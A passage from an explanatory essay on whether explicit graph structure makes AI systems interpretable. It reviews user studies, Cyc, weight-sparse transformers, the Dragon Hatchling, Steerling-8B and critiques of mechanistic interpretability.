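Graphs helped with verbal problems only on the hard questions, where people followed wrong arguments 20 points less often and made successful corrections 18 points more often. The benefit was also concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. When correct arguments are included, the improvement in trust on hard questions was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.064). So "better calibrated" fairly describes how people handled wrong arguments but somewhat overstates the improvement in their decisions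 overall.

Wang and colleagues think the graphs suited the verbal problems because each node matched a reasoning step that people could check. For visual puzzles, people had to check claims against the shapes, and the graph gave them more abstract statements to keep in mind. People also spent less time on each visual problem with a graph (28 seconds) than with text (37 seconds), perhaps because the tidy layout persuaded them before they had checked the claims. Several participants asked for highlights on the picture itself. A part-whole graph could provide these by linking each node to a region of the picture, but the researchers didn't test this design.

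The graphs were displays, not records of a model's computation. For the wrong arguments, the researchers picked an incorrect answer at random and had the language model argue for it. The text stated the same relations as the graph, so the experiment compared drawn relations with written ones and didn't test whether people do better with relations than without them. Testing this with the parked car would mean giving one group a list of named parts and another group the same list with part-of edges. None of these experiments made that comparison.

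### Choosing an explanation and predicting with it

Hierarchies can be popular without being informative. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) built a robot that joins group conversations and decides whom to address and what kind of thing to say. One version of its network makes both choices at once. Another works in steps, for example deciding first to start a new topic, then to ask a question, and then to address the whole group.

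Twenty people watched video clips of the robot and compared explanations based on the two versions. In 80 side-by-side judgements, they chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times. They accepted both seven times and neither five times. The preference for hierarchical explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.014). But when people rated the explanations separately, average satisfaction was 3.59 for hierarchical and 3.34 for flat, and that difference was not significant.

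Nigro and colleagues also paused clips just before the robot spoke and asked people to predict whom it would address and what it would do. Their predictions weren't significantly more accurate with hierarchical explanations than with flat ones or none. Each person saw only two clips with each type of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task was also hard because several actions were often plausible.

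The explanations came from decision trees that imitated the choices of the robot's network, and a language model put the trees' reasoning into sentences. Rudin's objection to imitations therefore applies, and people might have struggled to predict the robot because the explanations described it badly.

Graphs recovered from a language model are closer to the model's own computation, but there is little evidence yet on how well people use them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports a study in which 18 computer science students explored a website that shows such graphs alongside heat maps and other analyses. A second AI model explained each display in plain language. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the most experienced students got all of them right. The students also rated the graph page higher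 than the heat-map page.

No group saw only the graphs or only the written explanations, so the students may have learned most of what they knew from the text. The questions tested whether they understood the displays, and a student could answer them all without being able to predict what the language model would do with a new prompt.

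## Can explicit structure stay readable in large models?

The graphs in these experiments were small enough to fit on a screen. A language model has to represent millions of facts, and the number of possible relations grows faster than the number of things to relate. In a graph with n nodes, an edge could join any of

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. That is 6 pairs for the four nodes of the parked car, 1,225 for 50 nodes and 499,500 for 1,000. Typed edges raise the count further. With ten kinds of relation, each able to run in either direction, 1,000 nodes allow almost ten million different edges.

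A large graph can be readable only if nearly all of these edges are missing. If the average node has six edges, a graph of 1,000 nodes has 3,000, and doubling the nodes only doubles the edges. A reader looking up a typical node has six edges to read, however big the graph is. Chains of reasoning are harder to follow, because up to 30 more nodes lie two steps away and up to 150 lie three steps away, well past the suggested limit of 32 concepts per explanation.

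Grouping nodes into modules and levels helps keep a large graph readable. If designers split the 1,000 nodes into 50 modules of 20, each module has 190 pairs of nodes, which makes 9,500 in total. An upper graph with one node per module adds 1,225 pairs. The total is about 2% of the original number, and a reader can start with the upper graph and open only the modules that matter. But the modules must be mostly independent, because a single edge in the upper graph could represent anything from one link to all 400 possible links between two modules.

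### Common sense written by hand

Cyc was the most determined attempt to write such a structure by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely bother to write down. Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, which are facts and rules in formal logic. That is roughly 40 axioms per person per working day.

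By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million axioms, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The number of terms had grown 15-fold, so the number of possible pairs had grown 225-fold, to more than a trillion. The number of axioms had grown only about 25-fold, so Cyc had stayed sparse, with some 16 axioms per term. This comparison is rough because an axiom can mention several terms. At ten seconds per axiom, a person would still need 34 working years to read them all.

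A reader can check one answer from Cyc without reading every axiom. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request, such as for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was meant to return each matching patient with the chain of logic that selected them. The chain contains only the axioms Cyc used, so it is faithful to the system's reasoning and can be short even when the knowledge base is enormous. But when Cyc misses a patient because nobody wrote the necessary axiom, there is no chain for doctors to check.

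Cyc also had modules, called microtheories. The axioms in a microtheory share a set of assumptions and should be consistent with one another, but two microtheories can disagree. For example, vampires can exist in a microtheory about *Dracula* but not in one about biology. A reader therefore has to know which microtheory an axiom belongs to before relying on it.

Opinions of Cyc differ sharply. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) concludes that Doug Lenat's 40-year attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic failed. Ken Forbus, an AI researcher who used Cyc's representations for decades, called it the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could scale to significant portions of common sense, in an email that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. Marcus, who worked with Lenat on his last paper, took a middle view, saying that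 Lenat "never completely succeeded" (quoted in the memorial notice *Douglas B. Lenat*).

Liu and Forbus can both be right, because a system can represent a great deal of common sense and still fall far short of general intelligence. Cyc's record on readability is fairly good, since people could follow individual inferences even with millions of axioms. But reaching that scale took some 2,000 person-years, and today's language models answer a far wider range of questions without handwritten axioms.

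### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get a sparse graph from training instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to nearly every position in the vector it reads. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

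The researchers treated each nonzero weight as an edge. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that passes through the network. They looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average values while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes left unfrozen formed the circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes are necessary for the tasks.

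The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges in the whole network, including those nine, so a reader might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

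Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket gives a signal of 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

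Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also got the model to close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable too. The researchers used the graph to predict mistakes on new inputs, which is unusually strong evidence that it is useful. But they were experts studying their own models, and each of the three circuits they interpreted took about a day's work. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts that the simplified diagram omits add another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

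At a fixed total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, models were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability. In harder tasks, some nodes still served several functions.

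A small circuit for one task also doesn't show whether an edge means the same thing outside that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

### A graph that changes as it reads

The Dragon Hatchling, from the company Pathway, is a language model whose designers describe it as a network of neurons joined by synapses. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, base it on two rules:

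- An active neuron adds its activity, multiplied by the strength of the synapse, to the input of the next neuron.
- When activity in one neuron leads to activity in another, the synapse between them strengthens by the product of the two activities.

If an activity of 0.5 in one neuron leads to an activity of 0.4 in another, the synapse between them strengthens by 0.2. When the first neuron later reaches an activity of 1, it passes an extra 0.2 to the second. The synapses therefore store the model's memory of the text, and a person can in principle inspect them one at a time.

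The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained stores three tables with 256 numbers per neuron instead of this graph. For a model with 32,768 neurons, the tables hold about 25 million numbers in all, while storing the graph would take over a billion entries for each set of connections. Multiplying two of the tables gives a strength for every pair of neurons, so the connections are dense, although about 5% of the neurons are active at any time.

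The researchers discarded weak connections to recover a sparse graph. In one block of 8,192 neurons, 46,820 of the 67 million possible connections exceeded their threshold, or fewer than six per neuron. The neurons also formed clusters, although nobody had designed any modules. But the model still uses the connections below the threshold, so the graph, like a pruned attribution graph, is an incomplete description of the model.

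The Dragon Hatchling scaled with little penalty compared with the sparse transformers. From 10 million to a billion parameters, it roughly matched GPT-2-type transformers, a 2019 design, with the same number of parameters and the same training data. Pathway (2026) has since reported a 150-million-parameter version that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, at unusually low cost.

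The evidence on interpretability is much narrower. The researchers searched for synapses that distinguished sentences about a chosen topic, and found one that strengthened at mentions of currencies in both English and French. They tested it on 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics. The synapse had a higher value for the currency sentence in well over 90% of the possible currency-politics pairs. Because the sentences were new, the result is unlikely to be an accident of the search. But the test covered only one synapse, so it doesn't show how many others have a meaning people would recognise.

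In another experiment, they joined two translation models by placing their neurons side by side. Both models had started from the same Spanish training, then one had trained on French and the other on Portuguese. Without further training, the combined model translated French and Portuguese into English almost as well as the original models had. When it translated from English, it mixed the three other languages. Clear boundaries between groups of neurons made the models easy to join, but didn't keep the groups from interfering with each other.

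### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, gave a much larger language model a layer of named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the model, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in missing words in blocks instead of writing strictly one word at a time. A longer report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal vector into three parts:

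vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a name, a direction and a strength. Unknown concepts also have directions and strengths, but no labels from people or other models. The residual is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, every candidate word's score splits into the same three parts. In a made-up example, "cream" after "Alice likes ice" might score 5.0, with 3.0 from the known concept "dessert", 0.4 from other known concepts, 1.2 from unknown concepts and 0.4 from the residual.

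The parts always add up, even if the concept names are wrong, because the residual absorbs any difference. If somebody replaced the direction for "dessert" with the one for "tax law", the total would still be 5.0. The names become informative only through training, which rewards the model for predicting concept labels and randomly switches off the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

A project of this size needs labels for more text than people could annotate. Guide Labs built an automated system that reduced hundreds of millions of tags to over 33,000 concepts and then labelled more than a trillion tokens. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from words associated with each. They reported a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. The automated names averaged 3.98, names by other people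 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but the ratings don't test whether Steerling uses the concepts in the same way.

Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the labels better and relied less on the residual. Those measurements were automated, so they don't show whether people could predict or correct the larger models more easily.

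In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one critic objected that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Steerling's design partly addresses this objection, because a concept's direction is part of the vector that produces the next word, and changing the concept's strength changes the scores for possible next words. But most of the transformer's computation happens before that point. A user can see that the "dessert" concept raised the score for "cream", but not how the earlier layers arrived at "dessert" or what else its strength might encode.

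| System | Nodes with names | Edges | Largest size | Cost | Evidence of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | yes | typed relations | 24.5 million axioms by 2017 | about 2,000 person-years | chains of logic for single answers |
| Gao and colleagues | only after analysis | positive or negative weights | interpretable up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation | circuit size, three circuits studied by hand |
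| Kosowski and colleagues | only after analysis | connection strengths | 1 billion parameters | little or none against GPT-2-type models | a few synapses, one tested on 100 sentences |
| Guide Labs | over 33,000 | none between concepts in the layer | 8 billion parameters | about 10% below models with more computation | ratings of names, automated measures |

None of the three language models has typed relations, so none has a part-of edge from a wheel to a car.

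### Will general methods overtake built-in structure?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against built-in structure in his 2019 essay The Bitter Lesson. He argued that general methods that can use more computation, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but later held back progress. Part-whole graphs build in simple ideas about space and objects, which Sutton specifically warned against.

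Cyc fits his account well. The newer systems fit it less neatly, because their designers restrict the form of the representation and let training supply most of the content. Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections without deciding what any of them should mean. Guide Labs did choose a vocabulary, but generated it with an automated system, so more computation could extend it. If the loss from the concept layer stays constant as models grow, larger models won't necessarily make this kind of structure obsolete.

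Sutton was also writing about performance. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate system if its doctors could check the reasoning, but it would be much less likely to accept one that needed 1,000 times the computation. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse transformers to close that gap, because computer chips process solid blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones.

Researchers have proposed training a sparse model alongside a dense one and learning translations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. People could keep using the more efficient dense model, but the sparse model's graph would again be an explanation of a separate system, and researchers would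 have to test whether it matches how the dense model works.

### Do short explanations leave out the dangerous cases?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the very goal of a readable explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. A short account can describe the general pattern, but it has to omit many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

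Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms.

The bracket circuit shows, on a small scale, that a short explanation can reveal rare failures if they follow from the main mechanism. The circuit's explanation fits in a sentence, yet the researchers used it to find unusual inputs that break the model. Such an explanation won't reveal failures that come from separate mechanisms, and large models may have a great many of these mechanisms.

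People also don't need to summarize a whole model in one paragraph. Cyc's chain of logic for a single patient can be short and still include every step behind the answer. For questions about all patients, a program could search the axioms for every rule that recommends a drug despite an allergy. The search would include rare rules as well as common ones, whereas a dense model has no list of rules to search. Logical consequences that depend on many axioms together would be much harder to find, since exact reasoning can require too much computation.

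The argument applies to any summary of a large graph, because leaving out edges can leave out exceptions. It applies differently to a graph small enough to read in full. If the system computes only with that graph, a reader can find every exception there, but the system may be too simple to handle unusual cases. Suppose a car's graph has nodes for pedestrians and bicycles but none for a person pushing a bicycle. An engineer might notice the gap before the car reached the road, but only by thinking of that case.

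The argument applies more strongly to Steerling than to such a graph. Steerling's vocabulary covers ideas that its labelling system found and named, so an idea too rare to be named could still influence the output through an unknown concept or the residual. A user who read only the named concepts would miss the unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.
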